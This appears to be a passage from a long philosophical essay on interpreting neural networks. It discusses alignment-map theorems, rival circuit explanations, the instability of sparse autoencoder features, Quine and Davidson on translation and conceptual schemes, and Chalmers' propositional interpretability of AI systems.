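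Training still reduced how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A non-linear map with eight layers was almost perfect even before training began, and it stayed that way throughout. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. So as the model learned to keep track of who was giving, the maps had less to compute. Researchers could therefore tell a trained model from an untrained one by how complex the map had to be, but not by how accurate the best map was.

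The learned maps worked on new sentences but failed when those sentences used names that were not in the maps' training data. This suggests they had partly memorised facts about particular names. A map that captured how the model represents the giver should have worked for Alice and Bob as well as for Juana and Kristi.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the **non-linear representation dilemma**. Researchers who allow every map learn nothing from a perfect score, but those who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores in some other form. For example, there is evidence that language models place the days of the week around a circle and numbers along a helix.

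### Counting the explanations

The theorem needs very powerful maps, but a network can have many explanations even without them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check nearly every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Even this simple function can be computed in several ways. We can check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or we can check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accept either. With a modest limit on length, 56 different formulas compute XOR.

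The researchers first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed, and found 85 that worked perfectly. They then found an average of about 536 ways to read each circuit's units as logical steps such as "and" and "or", or more than 45,000 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting with only two formulas and searching for places in the network that responded correctly to interchange interventions. They found 159, with perfect matches for both formulas.

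As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of readings found through circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

These totals may overstate the conflict, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they propose the same algorithm and differ only about which neurons carry it out. A network might well do the same thing in two places. The cases where a network matches two different formulas are harder to dismiss. The researchers suggest stricter tests that would account for every part of the network, including the parts an explanation leaves out, which might rule out many of the rival explanations. They also think that findings about such tiny networks may not carry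 over to large language models, but that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should explain why.

For language models, the best evidence of rival readings comes from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into candidate features. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and the same data, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if its best match in the other autoencoder was close enough. On Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. On a much smaller Pythia model the figure was 42%, and with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features appeared in only one. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Some other autoencoder designs gave more consistent results, but *Understanding AI from the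 Inside*, a review from November 2026, still reports that often fewer than half of the features stay the same.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to study the features that change from one run to the next. Most features turned up either in nearly every run or in almost none, and on average a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs. The stable features carried most of the information that mattered for the model's predictions, and removing them did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to concern superficial things, such as punctuation or fragments of words.

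Taken together, the unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of activation space, but the autoencoders described it with different axes, much as one person might describe our ticket buyers as adults and children and another as people and children. Gerasimov and colleagues then built an artificial example in which they knew the true features. The autoencoders again found the right region but not the right features within it, so disagreement between runs doesn't show that there are no true features to find.

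### Ways to choose between readings

The obvious response to the dilemma is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues found that the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own performance more closely than the accuracy of non-linear maps did. They find this suggestive, but say they can't turn the intuition into an argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may have learned part of the task. And allowing only linear maps assumes an answer to how a network stores information, which is one of the things we want to find out.

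We could instead allow every map and penalise complicated ones. Researchers had the same debate about probes, which can also learn a task instead of revealing what the network represents. They tried limiting how much a probe could memorise and measuring the length of its description, but never agreed on how to weigh accuracy against simplicity. Simplicity also depends on the vocabulary we start with. We can start with adults and children and define people as adults plus children, or start with people and children and define adults as people minus children, and neither definition looks simpler.

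Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that an explanation should match a network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. This rules out rivals that only predict the right answers, but not Sutter and colleagues' maps, which can make the steps of any suitable algorithm match. Their view of good explanations as compressions, which let us reproduce many observations from a short description, is more helpful here. If we count the alignment map as part of the explanation, then a map that contains its own solution to the task is a poor compression. This gives us a reason to reject the perfect maps of untrained models, although it won't decide between closely matched explanations. Geiger and colleagues likewise think that prediction and generalisation are the best place to look for limits on maps, and the failure on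 unfamiliar names is the kind of evidence they would need.

A network may also have a preferred vocabulary, its neurons. ReLU and similar steps act on each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons' values before such a step generally changes the network's output. This makes neurons a less arbitrary starting point than any other set of directions. Everyone who studies the same network also finds the same neurons, whatever random numbers their tools started from.

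This is useful mainly if the neurons make sense, and several studies from late 2026 suggest that most of them do. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimated that in one large language model roughly 90% of these have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a similar model. A second model used these descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that its contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

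Cammarata's figures call for caution because, as he says, they depend on what we count as one thing. In an example from Shone and Dunlap, one neuron adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron covers two unrelated subjects if we describe it by what activates it, but it has one simple job if we describe it by what it adds to the output. Model size may matter as well. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need more neurons for each token but a smaller share of the neurons they have. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

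A preferred vocabulary for neurons may not extend to the whole network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to pack extra features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, but not in the neurons. That would fit the mathematics of the ticket example, since the residual stream is where we can still rotate the axes.

### Indeterminacy or underdetermination?

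Quine's thesis applies only if rival readings fit all the facts and still contradict each other. Most of the cases above fail at least one condition. Two sets of axes for the same region don't contradict each other if we can convert each into the other. Quine's translators couldn't convert their translations this way, because each rejected the other's. Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial example had a right answer that the tool missed, which is ordinary underdetermination. The thousands of explanations of an XOR network also look mostly like underdetermination, since they depend partly on how weak the tests were, and there were fewer of them when the network had more to do.

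The theorem comes closer to what Quine had in mind. It shows that different algorithms can pass every interchange intervention, so more of these experiments would never distinguish them. This extends part of his argument to evidence from inside the network. But the theorem does not address how much of the computation the map performs, or whether a map learned from some names will work for others. Scientists routinely use facts like these to choose between theories.

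Which algorithm a network runs is a question about a physical mechanism, so by Quine's own standard it seems to belong with physics rather than translation. He accepted that there are facts in physics despite rival theories. He could reply that our measure of simplicity is only a convention. That is plausible when the choice is between "adults" and "people", but much less so when one of the maps contains a complete solution to the task.

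Proxy functions still leave open what the network's states refer to, even if everyone agrees about the neurons, the algorithm and the map. None of the replies in this debate addresses that question. If Quine's indeterminacy applies to networks, it is most likely to be found in reference.

The theorem does not show that every network is translatable, even though any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to an algorithm that humans wrote for it. The untrained Pythia models also matched the human algorithm perfectly, although they could not identify who was giving the mango. A network that solved the task using distinctions no human could grasp might get the same score, because the map would supply the human concepts.

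## Davidson's argument that no conceptual scheme is untranslatable

Quine's linguist could always complete at least one translation manual. Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that the idea of a language no manual could translate makes no sense, because we would have no grounds for calling such a thing a language. He was arguing against *conceptual relativism*, the view that people's systems of concepts can differ so much that what counts as real in one doesn't count as real in another.

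Davidson noticed that relativists' own examples tend to count against them. The American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf claimed that Hopi, a Native American language, contains a metaphysics too foreign to "be calibrated" with English, yet he used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean. Kuhn describes how scientists thought before a revolution, but he does so in the language that came after it. Relativists speak of different points of view, but we can only compare two points of view if we can describe both within a common framework. If we can do that, they aren't as hard to compare as relativists claim.

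### Schemes as sets of languages

Davidson first connects schemes to languages. People with different schemes, he says, speak different languages, but speakers of different languages can share a scheme if their languages can be translated into each other. He therefore treats a **conceptual scheme** as a set of languages that can all be translated into one another. If schemes were separate from languages, we would have to imagine a mind with its own categories using a language with different ones, and ask which categories took precedence.

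Davidson then asks whether any language could fail to translate into ours. The failure would be *complete* if no significant range of its sentences translated, and *partial* if some range did and some didn't.

One short argument that translation can't fail completely is that any evidence that we couldn't interpret an activity would also be evidence that the activity wasn't speech. Davidson thinks this conclusion is true, but that asserting it without further argument makes translatability part of the definition of a language. He finds more support in the connection between speaking and believing. Someone who asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright presents herself as believing it, and we could hardly attribute such a specific belief to her unless we could translate her words. But he admits this connection is too unclear to settle the matter.

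New vocabulary doesn't show that speakers have a new scheme, either. Davidson imagines that he is Minister of Scientific Language and orders people to talk about bodily states instead of emotions and intentions. Even if everyone obeys, he can't tell whether they have given up the old concepts, because they may use the new phrases exactly as they once used "angry" and "hopeful".

So relativists need a way to recognise a language without translating it. They usually propose that something is a language if it has a certain relation to a neutral *content*, either the world or sensory experience, that all schemes share. Davidson calls this division between scheme and content the third dogma of empiricism. (Quine had attacked two others, the division between truths of meaning and truths of fact, and the idea that each sentence has its own share of empirical content.) The writers Davidson discusses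 say that a scheme either *organises* this content or *fits* it.

### Organising a closet

A language can organise the world only by sorting the things in it, just as we can organise a closet only by arranging the shoes and shirts inside. Davidson accepts that one language may have an expression that matches none in another, like the islanders' short sentence for both half-brothers and pelicans. But we can describe such a mismatch only because both languages pick out largely the same objects. So the idea that languages organise the world makes sense of local failures of translation, but not of a complete failure.

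He says much the same about organising experience. To be organised, experience has to come in pieces, such as losing a button, stubbing a toe or hearing an oboe. A language that sorted pieces like these would be very like ours. A language that organised only experiences would leave out knives and forks, railroads and mountains.

The first of these points about experience shows only that we would have to describe the pieces in familiar terms. It doesn't follow that the speakers divide their experience where we do. This matters for a neural network because we want to find out where its divisions fall.

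### Fitting the evidence and being true

Only whole sentences and theories can fit experience, because only they can agree or disagree with evidence. By evidence, relativists mean all possible evidence, past, present and future. Davidson says that a theory that fits all of this is simply true, although one that fits only the evidence so far may be false. Saying that a theory fits the facts adds nothing to saying that it is true. For "My skin is warm" to be true, my skin has to be warm, and we can explain this by mentioning skin, without an extra thing called a fact or an experience. An alternative scheme would therefore have to be "largely true but not translatable". Davidson adds "largely" because people who share a scheme can still disagree about details.

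Quine would have had reason to object here, because he believed that two rival theories of physics can both fit all possible observations. If the theories contradict each other, they can't both be true. Aune (1987), in *Conceptual Relativism*, objects instead that we might reject an alternative scheme because it gives a false picture of the world, so we can't assume that every scheme has to fit anything.

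The next step relies on the Polish logician Alfred Tarski. His **Convention T** is a test for theories of truth. A satisfactory theory for a language *L* must imply, for every sentence *s* of *L*, a statement of the form

$$s \text{ is true if and only if } p .$$

If *L* is English, we replace *p* with the sentence itself. Otherwise, we replace it with an English translation. So "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. If a sentence had no English translation, we would have nothing to write in place of *p*. Davidson thinks that Convention T captures our best intuition about how we use the word "true". He concludes that we don't understand truth, as it applies to language, independently of translation, and therefore can't make sense of the idea of a language that is true but untranslatable.

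Aune finds this far from evident. When we call a remark true, we mean that certain objects are the way it describes them, and whether they are doesn't depend on translation. We can also imagine a speaker of an untranslatable language who writes a theory of truth in that language, using its own sentences in place of *p*, without needing English. Davidson could reply that we would have to translate some of her theory to know that it was about truth. That is a fair point about how we would find out, but it doesn't show that her sentences couldn't be true.

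### When only some sentences resist

To deal with partial failure of translation, Davidson describes **radical interpretation**, in which we work out a speaker's beliefs and the meanings of her words together, knowing neither at the start. Our evidence is which sentences she holds true. Whether she holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what she believes, so we have to separate the two.

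Suppose that a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both boats have two masts, but they differ in the position of the smaller one. If your friend has good eyesight and a clear view, he is more likely to be using the word "yawl" differently from you than to have mistaken a ketch for a yawl. We make adjustments like this all the time, and we can make them only because we assume that the speaker is right about most other things. Davidson calls this assumption *charity* and says we must make it to understand anyone.

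The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998) stresses the role of causes in this method. An interpreter takes a speaker's remark to be about whatever in their shared surroundings caused both the remark and her own response. This is why Davidson thinks others' beliefs can't differ too much from ours.

If a speaker rejects a sentence that we translate as something we firmly believe, we can say that she has a different concept or that she has a different opinion. Davidson says that no principle or evidence forces us to choose the first description, so partial failures of translation give the idea of different schemes no firm meaning. He doesn't conclude that everyone has the same scheme, because if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being one either.

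His argument works well for "yawl", a word that both friends use, but less well where one side has no word at all. Someone who has never heard of neutrinos doesn't disagree with physicists about their mass, so we can't redescribe the missing concept as a false belief. Davidson has already granted that a word in one language may match nothing in another. His argument therefore allows local gaps between vocabularies, which is all that Kuhn eventually claimed.

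### People who never grow past nine

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel accused Davidson of idealism, in the sense that nothing can exist unless we could conceive of it. Edward (2009) sets out the argument in *Nagel on Conceivability*. People with a permanent mental age of nine can't grasp some truths that we can. There could be beings whose minds are as far above ours as ours are above the minds of these people, and they might understand things that we never could.

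Edward defends Davidson with an example. A child who knows the rules of chess sees a player resign and asks why. The players show him on the board that the other side could force checkmate in four moves. He doesn't follow, and tests show that he never will, even though he has every concept the explanation uses, such as king and move. So we can sometimes state a truth in someone's language without his being able to understand it. Superior beings might likewise state truths that translate into English but that no human could follow. Davidson can accept this, because he denied only that there are truths we couldn't translate.

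This answers the charge of idealism, but it leaves open the possibility that machines are translatable without being intelligible. A correct description of a network's behaviour might use only everyday concepts but run to ten million clauses, in which case it would be translatable in Davidson's sense even though nobody would understand it.

The chess example also leaves out the harder part of Nagel's case. Besides getting lost in long explanations, his children lack many mathematical concepts and could never acquire them. If everyone were like them, their language would have no words for most of mathematics and no way to introduce any. We could translate everything they said, but they couldn't translate one of our mathematics textbooks. Davidson explicitly set aside cases where translation works in only one direction, so his argument doesn't cover this one.

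Davidson's best reply is that the children and adults would still agree about food, weather and most of what they see, so translation would fail only partially. This preserves his claim that complete failure makes no sense. But he would have to concede that one group could permanently lack some of another's concepts, and a few such concepts in a machine would matter a great deal.

### A chain of translators

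Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Each translation might be good enough on its own, but small losses could add up along a chain of languages. If each link lost a tenth of the remaining sentences, only about 12% would be left after twenty links. The chain might end in a language that we couldn't translate at all.

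Davidson asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating Plutonian. She might tell us so, but then we should wonder whether we had translated *her* correctly.

That doubt seems hasty. If our translations of Saturnian had worked for years in trade and astronomy, one surprising remark about Plutonian would be a poor reason to give them up. We might also see the Saturnian talk to Plutonians and come back knowing which of their ships were due to arrive.

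Davidson could have given a better reply. If the Saturnian learned about the ships from Plutonians, she could tell us in Saturnian, and we could put it into English. We would then have translated some Plutonian. Translation would fail completely only if nothing the Plutonians said could be carried through Saturnian into English, and then we would have little evidence beyond the Saturnian's word that she understood them. That would be weak evidence, but still some evidence, for a language that we couldn't translate.

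### Are schemes really languages?

*In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that Davidson equivocates when he infers that there are no alternative conceptual schemes because there are no untranslatable languages. It draws its counterexamples from Davidson's own work.

Aune shows how two people can speak the same language but have different conceptual schemes. Traditional zoology grouped snakes and turtles together as reptiles, while a classification based on DNA puts turtles closer to birds than to snakes. Bertrand Russell treated a chair as a series of brief events, while other philosophers have treated lasting objects as basic and defined events in terms of them. Aune regards Russell's system and its rivals as different conceptual schemes, and English speakers can state them all.

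Davidson can reply that he never objected to differences like these. He allows modest contrasts that a single language can describe, and denies only dramatic ones that no single language could. This seems right, but it means he has refuted less than he announced. He set out to show that the very idea of a conceptual scheme makes no sense, but Aune's version makes sense. A network that sorted animals by an unfamiliar principle would have an alternative scheme in Aune's sense, and zoologists could probably explain it to us.

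Aune also thinks "translation" is ambiguous. Whorf translated a one-word sentence of Nootka, a language of the Pacific coast of Canada, as "he invites people to a feast". He complained that this translation has a subject and a predicate, which he thought Nootka sentences lack. The word's parts concern cooking, a result, eating, those who eat and going for them, so a closer paraphrase is "he goes for eaters of cooked food". Aune would say that Nootka translates into English in the weak sense that we can roughly paraphrase it, but perhaps not in the strong sense of matching it part by part.

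Someone who couldn't match the parts might still speak Nootka well. Aune points out that successful conversation with native speakers would show that she understood it. This is a serious problem for Davidson, whose argument requires that we can recognise a language only by translating it. He could answer that anyone who speaks both languages could at least offer rough paraphrases, as Whorf did, and that these count as translation. If they do count, then almost any language we can learn is translatable, but we can infer much less from his conclusion about how closely its concepts match ours.

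### Something we could never recognise

Much of this argument concerns what we could recognise, describe or have evidence for. Concluding that an untranslatable scheme couldn't exist requires a further step.

McGinn distinguishes these claims in *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*. He argues that to think about someone's concept of red, I must have that concept myself. So if I can think about the concepts in an alien scheme, I have them too, and the scheme isn't alien. If I don't have them, I can point at the alien and say "his conceptual scheme", but I don't know what I am talking about. McGinn concludes that we can't conceive of a wholly alien scheme, but he allows that there might be one.

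Even his claim about what we can conceive is open to question. Someone who has never studied chemistry can think that chemists have concepts she lacks. She picks these out by what chemists do with them. McGinn would say that her concepts overlap with theirs and that she could learn the rest, but she doesn't need to learn any chemistry to have this thought. Picking out the concepts this way is a form of designation, and it gives her more than merely pointing would.

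Davidson's view of belief might give a reason to think that an unrecognisable scheme *couldn't* exist. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* explains that he saw beliefs as "constructs" of the theories we use to interpret people and explain their actions, not as objects in the mind. If a belief is nothing more than what a good interpreter would attribute, there can't be beliefs that no interpreter could ever find. But this theory of mind is controversial. Anyone who thinks that beliefs are inner states, which exist whether or not an interpreter could identify them, can accept that we would never recognise an alien scheme and still think one could exist.

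### One world or several

Philosophers have recently argued over whether language models have a world of their own. *The Computational Search for Unity* (Fazi, 2024) argues that a model combines its many internal representations into a stable, if imperfect, whole. Fazi calls this whole a "representational reality", internal to computation. On her view, the model doesn't refer to anything outside itself, so this reality is self-contained and differs from ours. The model can connect the English word "sea" with the Italian word "mare", but not with memories of childhood summers by the Mediterranean.

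Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, agrees that models produce real language but thinks Davidson's argument rules out the separate world. When a model makes something up, we can call this a mistake only if we take most of its sentences to be about the same things as ours. The model has no senses, but it learned from the words of people who do, and those words connect it indirectly to the world they describe. Denson also doubts that the missing summers mark a boundary. With enough Mediterranean poetry in its training data, a model might associate "mare" with childhood as well as most people do.

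In her reply, *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models* (2025), Fazi says that made-up facts are mistakes only from a human point of view. The model is continuing a text in a likely way, as it always does. We share tokens with the model, but we needn't share an ontology. She distinguishes a world for machines, a world for humans, and a third that they share. We would likewise have to build a common space with visitors from another planet, who would still have come from a world of their own. She denies that this is relativism, and says that the main issue is the lack of any common ground in experience, not translation.

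The weakest part of this reply is Fazi's claim that, from the model's perspective, its outputs are true as long as they fit its own internal representations. If a model writes that Paris is in Spain, the sentence is false, however well it fits those representations. If the words mean something else in the model's world, Fazi would have to say what they mean, and she would then be translating them. If her point is only that a model can produce likely text without checking whether it is true, she is right, but we can explain that without giving the model a world of its own.

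Denson's position has its own gap, because Davidson's interpreter begins with the sentences that a speaker holds true, and Denson doesn't assume that a model believes anything or holds anything true. He relies instead on the model's words being meaningful, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, the model isn't a speaker, so Davidson's argument gives us no reason to think that the model shares our world, though it wouldn't follow that the model has a world of its own.

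Even if Denson is right about the text that models write, the claim might not apply to their internal states. A person can speak ordinary English while her brain processes it in ways she couldn't describe.

### If activations are not a language

Denson addresses this difference himself. He says that translation neither happens nor fails between a model's internal vectors and the words we read, because translation connects one language with another and the vectors aren't a language. The model transforms words into numbers and numbers back into words. He compares the numbers to the electrical and chemical activity of a brain, which we need in order to speak but which isn't itself a language. If nothing could count as translating the numbers, he sees little reason to think that the model has a conceptual scheme of its own.

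"Could a Machine's Concepts Be Untranslatable?" is right that activations don't behave like the sentences in Davidson's argument. Nobody asserts an activation or holds it true. A list of 2,000 numbers, taken alone, isn't true or false, so it can't be "largely true but not translatable". This undermines any attempt to use Davidson's argument to prove either that a network has an untranslatable scheme or that every distinction inside a network must have a human equivalent.

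But the original question remains despite Denson's point. Tree rings aren't a language, yet we can say that a wide ring indicates a good growing season, and we can be wrong about it. Similarly, a reading of an activation can be correct, incorrect or incomplete even though the activation isn't a sentence. If every reading humans could produce left out part of what an activation represents, the network would contain something we couldn't put into human terms. This is the possibility people worry about, even if we might not want to call it a failure of translation.

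Research on internal mechanisms suggests that models have enough internal organisation to make this question worth asking. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a model can stop relying on memorised facts and form a compact circuit that connects them. It argues that such organisation could support something like understanding, but that models differ from people because they use many dissimilar mechanisms in parallel. We can describe this difference in plain English, as Whorf did with Hopi, so it isn't evidence of anything untranslatable. The research also shows that we can study how a model works without treating its activations as sentences.

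### A test that doesn't need a translation

Davidson looked for a way to recognise a language without translating it, and found none. Researchers have a test close to this for a network's internal states, though it detects representation, not language. They can check whether a state changes with some difference in the input, then swap the state between runs (an interchange intervention) to see whether the network uses it. They don't need a name for the difference, because they can specify it by listing the inputs on each side. The two opposite patterns in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B already meet part of this test, because steering with them has recognisable effects even though nobody has a settled description of what they stand for.

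Such a test needs limits, because Sutter and colleagues showed that a complicated enough alignment map can pass it even on an untrained network. With suitable limits, we could have good evidence that a network draws a distinction and uses it, even if every attempt to describe that distinction had failed. Davidson's argument doesn't show that this is incoherent, because our evidence wouldn't depend on interpreting anything as speech.

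Someone who shares Davidson's view of the mind could reply that we have found a working part, not a concept. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends as the room warms and switches off the heating, and bending it by hand does the same, but we don't think the thermostat has a concept of warmth. On his view, having that concept would require many connected beliefs that we could attribute to the thermostat, and we could attribute them only by interpreting it. Does a state inside a network have to belong to something we could interpret before it counts as a concept, or is it enough that the network uses the state to tell things apart?

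## Assuming agreement in order to interpret a model

To find out what a model believes, we have to attribute beliefs to it based on some evidence, whether or not Davidson was right that beliefs are only what a good interpreter would attribute. His method starts by assuming that the speaker mostly agrees with us. This works well for people because they live among the same things as we do and have roughly the same senses. It is riskier for a model that may know things we don't.

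### One piece of evidence, two unknowns

Suppose Kurt, a German speaker, says "Es regnet" while it is raining, and his interpreter knows no German. As with the friend who called a ketch a yawl, what Kurt says depends on both what he believes and what his words mean, so the interpreter can't work out either one separately.

The **principle of charity** lets an interpreter assume that Kurt, who says "Es regnet" while standing in the rain, believes that it is raining, as she would in his place. She can then guess that the sentence means that it is raining. She tests the guess by checking whether he rejects the sentence in dry weather and whether "regnet" makes sense in his other remarks. If either check fails, she has to revise the meaning she gave the sentence or the belief she attributed to him.

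An interpreter can be charitable and still think Kurt is wrong about some things. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson wanted the interpretation that makes a speaker most intelligible, and sometimes attributing a false belief does this better than attributing a true one. If Kurt says "Es regnet" when water from a garden sprinkler hits the window, we understand him best by supposing that he mistakenly thinks it is raining.

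Davidson's harder case is a speaker who calls emeralds blue. We can interpret her in two ways.

| Reading | What she means by "blue" | What she believes about the emerald | "That emerald is blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, ordinary concept | Blue | It is blue | False |
| True belief, unusual concept | Green | It is green | True |

Both readings fit her remark. If she also calls grass and limes blue, it is simpler to suppose that she means green by "blue" than that she is wrong about everything green. If she calls grass green and only emeralds blue, she more likely has a false belief about emeralds. But we could still say that her "blue" has an odd meaning that covers blue things and emeralds. Davidson thought nothing in the world settles the choice, though interpreters have to stick with whichever reading they pick. He compared the readings to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales,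 which give different numbers for the same temperature without making temperature any less real. So unlike Quine, he thought there are facts about meaning, which we can state in more than one way.

The comparison works less well once we consider what the speaker does. If she holds the emerald against a green door to match the paint, she probably doesn't believe that the emerald is blue. An interpreter could reply that she thinks the door is blue too, but each such reply attributes another error to her, and under the principle of charity, more errors make an interpretation worse.

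The same choice comes up with the image classifier described earlier, which output "wolf" whenever an image contained snow. We can say that it falsely believed there was a wolf, or that it correctly detected snow and its output "wolf" meant snow. If researchers found a state inside it that tracked snow but none that tracked wolves, the second description would fit the mechanism better. Someone who relied on the classifier to protect sheep would still need to know that its answer was wrong.

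### From a person to a neural network

Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour as evidence. In 1974 Lewis proposed a version in which she knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including those about his brain, and has to work out what he believes, wants and means. Under Lewis's principle of charity, she should treat Karl as believing what he *ought* to believe given his evidence, which may differ from hers. She should also find beliefs and desires that give Karl reasons for what he does, assume that he asserts only what he thinks very probable, and avoid giving his words needlessly complicated meanings.

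Lewis doubted that two readings could satisfy all his constraints perfectly and still give Karl radically different beliefs. If someone produced such a pair, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. This makes his position hard to refute, but researchers likewise tend to look for a better test when two readings of a network pass the same one.

Lewis admitted that nobody could carry out his project on a real person. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the project is much more realistic for an AI system, because researchers can know nearly everything about its computations. He calls it **propositional interpretability**. A *proposition* is something that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside". A *propositional attitude* is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true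 or giving it a 50% chance.

Most research on networks looks for single concepts, and Chalmers argues that this isn't enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew the whole proposition, we would still need to know whether it was a goal or a prediction. He proposes a *thought log*, a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

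To fill in such a log, we need a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers finds two ideas in most philosophical theories of content. The first is information, meaning that a state represents cats if it reliably occurs when cats are present. The second is use, meaning that a state represents cats if it leads to behaviour directed at cats. Probes test for information and interventions test for use. In one experiment he discusses, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used a probe to read from its activations whether a given square held a black piece. When they changed the activation to the pattern for a white piece, the network chose moves that suited a white piece on that square.

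The results are less clear for language models. Researchers edited one to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But it didn't complete the phrase "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome could do both, so it is hard to say whether the edit gave the model a false belief or only changed its responses to certain phrases. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that interpreters need evidence from behaviour as well as from mechanisms. This case supports that argument, since the researchers learned how limited their edit was by testing the model with more prompts.

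Chalmers accepts that a thermostat has representations and goals in a broad sense. He proposes "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind, so that researchers can interpret systems without first settling whether those systems really believe anything. He also allows that some of a system's propositions may not be expressible in our language. The log would then need new notation, which might still capture them imperfectly. His method therefore doesn't assume that everything in a network translates into present-day English.

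Chalmers also assumes less agreement than Davidson does. He thinks an AI system's psychology may be quite unlike ours, but he expects any system with beliefs and desires to act in ways it believes will get it what it wants, because this is part of having beliefs and desires. A system could do this while disagreeing with us about almost everything.

### Three difficulties for a thought log

The most detailed criticism comes from Tsvetkov, in *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, a draft written at Brown University. She first objects that a probe may assemble propositions that the network itself never assembles. The Othello network might store locations and colours separately, along with many rules of thumb connecting them. The best evidence that networks do more than this comes from what happens when a language model reads sentences such as "Bob lives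 in Peru" and "Alice lives in Laos". It adds one marker to its representations of Bob and Peru and another to those of Alice and Laos. Tsvetkov compares this to putting two files in the same folder, which doesn't merge them into one file. She wants to see a mechanism that joins the concepts into a single structure.

This standard may be too strict. If a network uses the shared marker to answer questions about where Bob lives, and gives the wrong country when researchers swap the markers, it seems fair to say that the network represents Bob as living in Peru, just as a filing system records which documents belong together by keeping them in the same folder. But Tsvetkov is right that successful decoding doesn't show that the network represents this, since the probe itself could be connecting Bob with Peru.

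Her second objection is that a network may store many features in overlapping directions. One activation might then partly match the belief that Alice admires Bob and also partly match a wish to visit Peru. This would increase the number of possible readings of concepts, of the propositions built from them, and of the attitudes towards those propositions. The late-2026 studies of neurons weaken this objection, because they suggest that most neurons have one main function. They don't remove it, since a model's tendency to refuse requests, for example, seems to involve several independent directions.

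Tsvetkov also presses a problem that Chalmers himself raised. If a system believes *p*, it arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so a complete log would never end. Chalmers suggests recording only the attitudes that are active at the time, but Tsvetkov doubts that this solves the problem so easily. The problem doesn't seem special to machines, though. Anyone who believes that Paris is in France would also agree that Paris is in France or Rome is in Spain, and biographers leave such beliefs out.

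### If a model's words mean nothing

We interpret people largely by what they say. For a language model, that evidence is in doubt if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that its words mean nothing without intentions behind them. In their main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally assumes she is talking about one. Most people would still judge that she said something false, so what she said depends on what she meant by "bat", even when all her listeners understand something else.

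They then extend the argument to words that aren't ambiguous. Any string of sounds or letters could have had countless meanings, and only the conventions of a language give it one. The speaker's intentions determine which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English. If a model has no intentions, nothing determines which language it is using, so its text has no literal meaning. They grant that people can still gain true beliefs and even knowledge from it.

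Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a speaker can sometimes borrow meaning from someone else. If Sita overhears the sentence about the bat and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat it was about, the original speaker's intention settles what she reports. They think such cases are rare. A model might borrow meanings in this way from the people whose text it learned from, but it also writes many sentences that nobody wrote before, and for those there may be no original speaker to appeal to.

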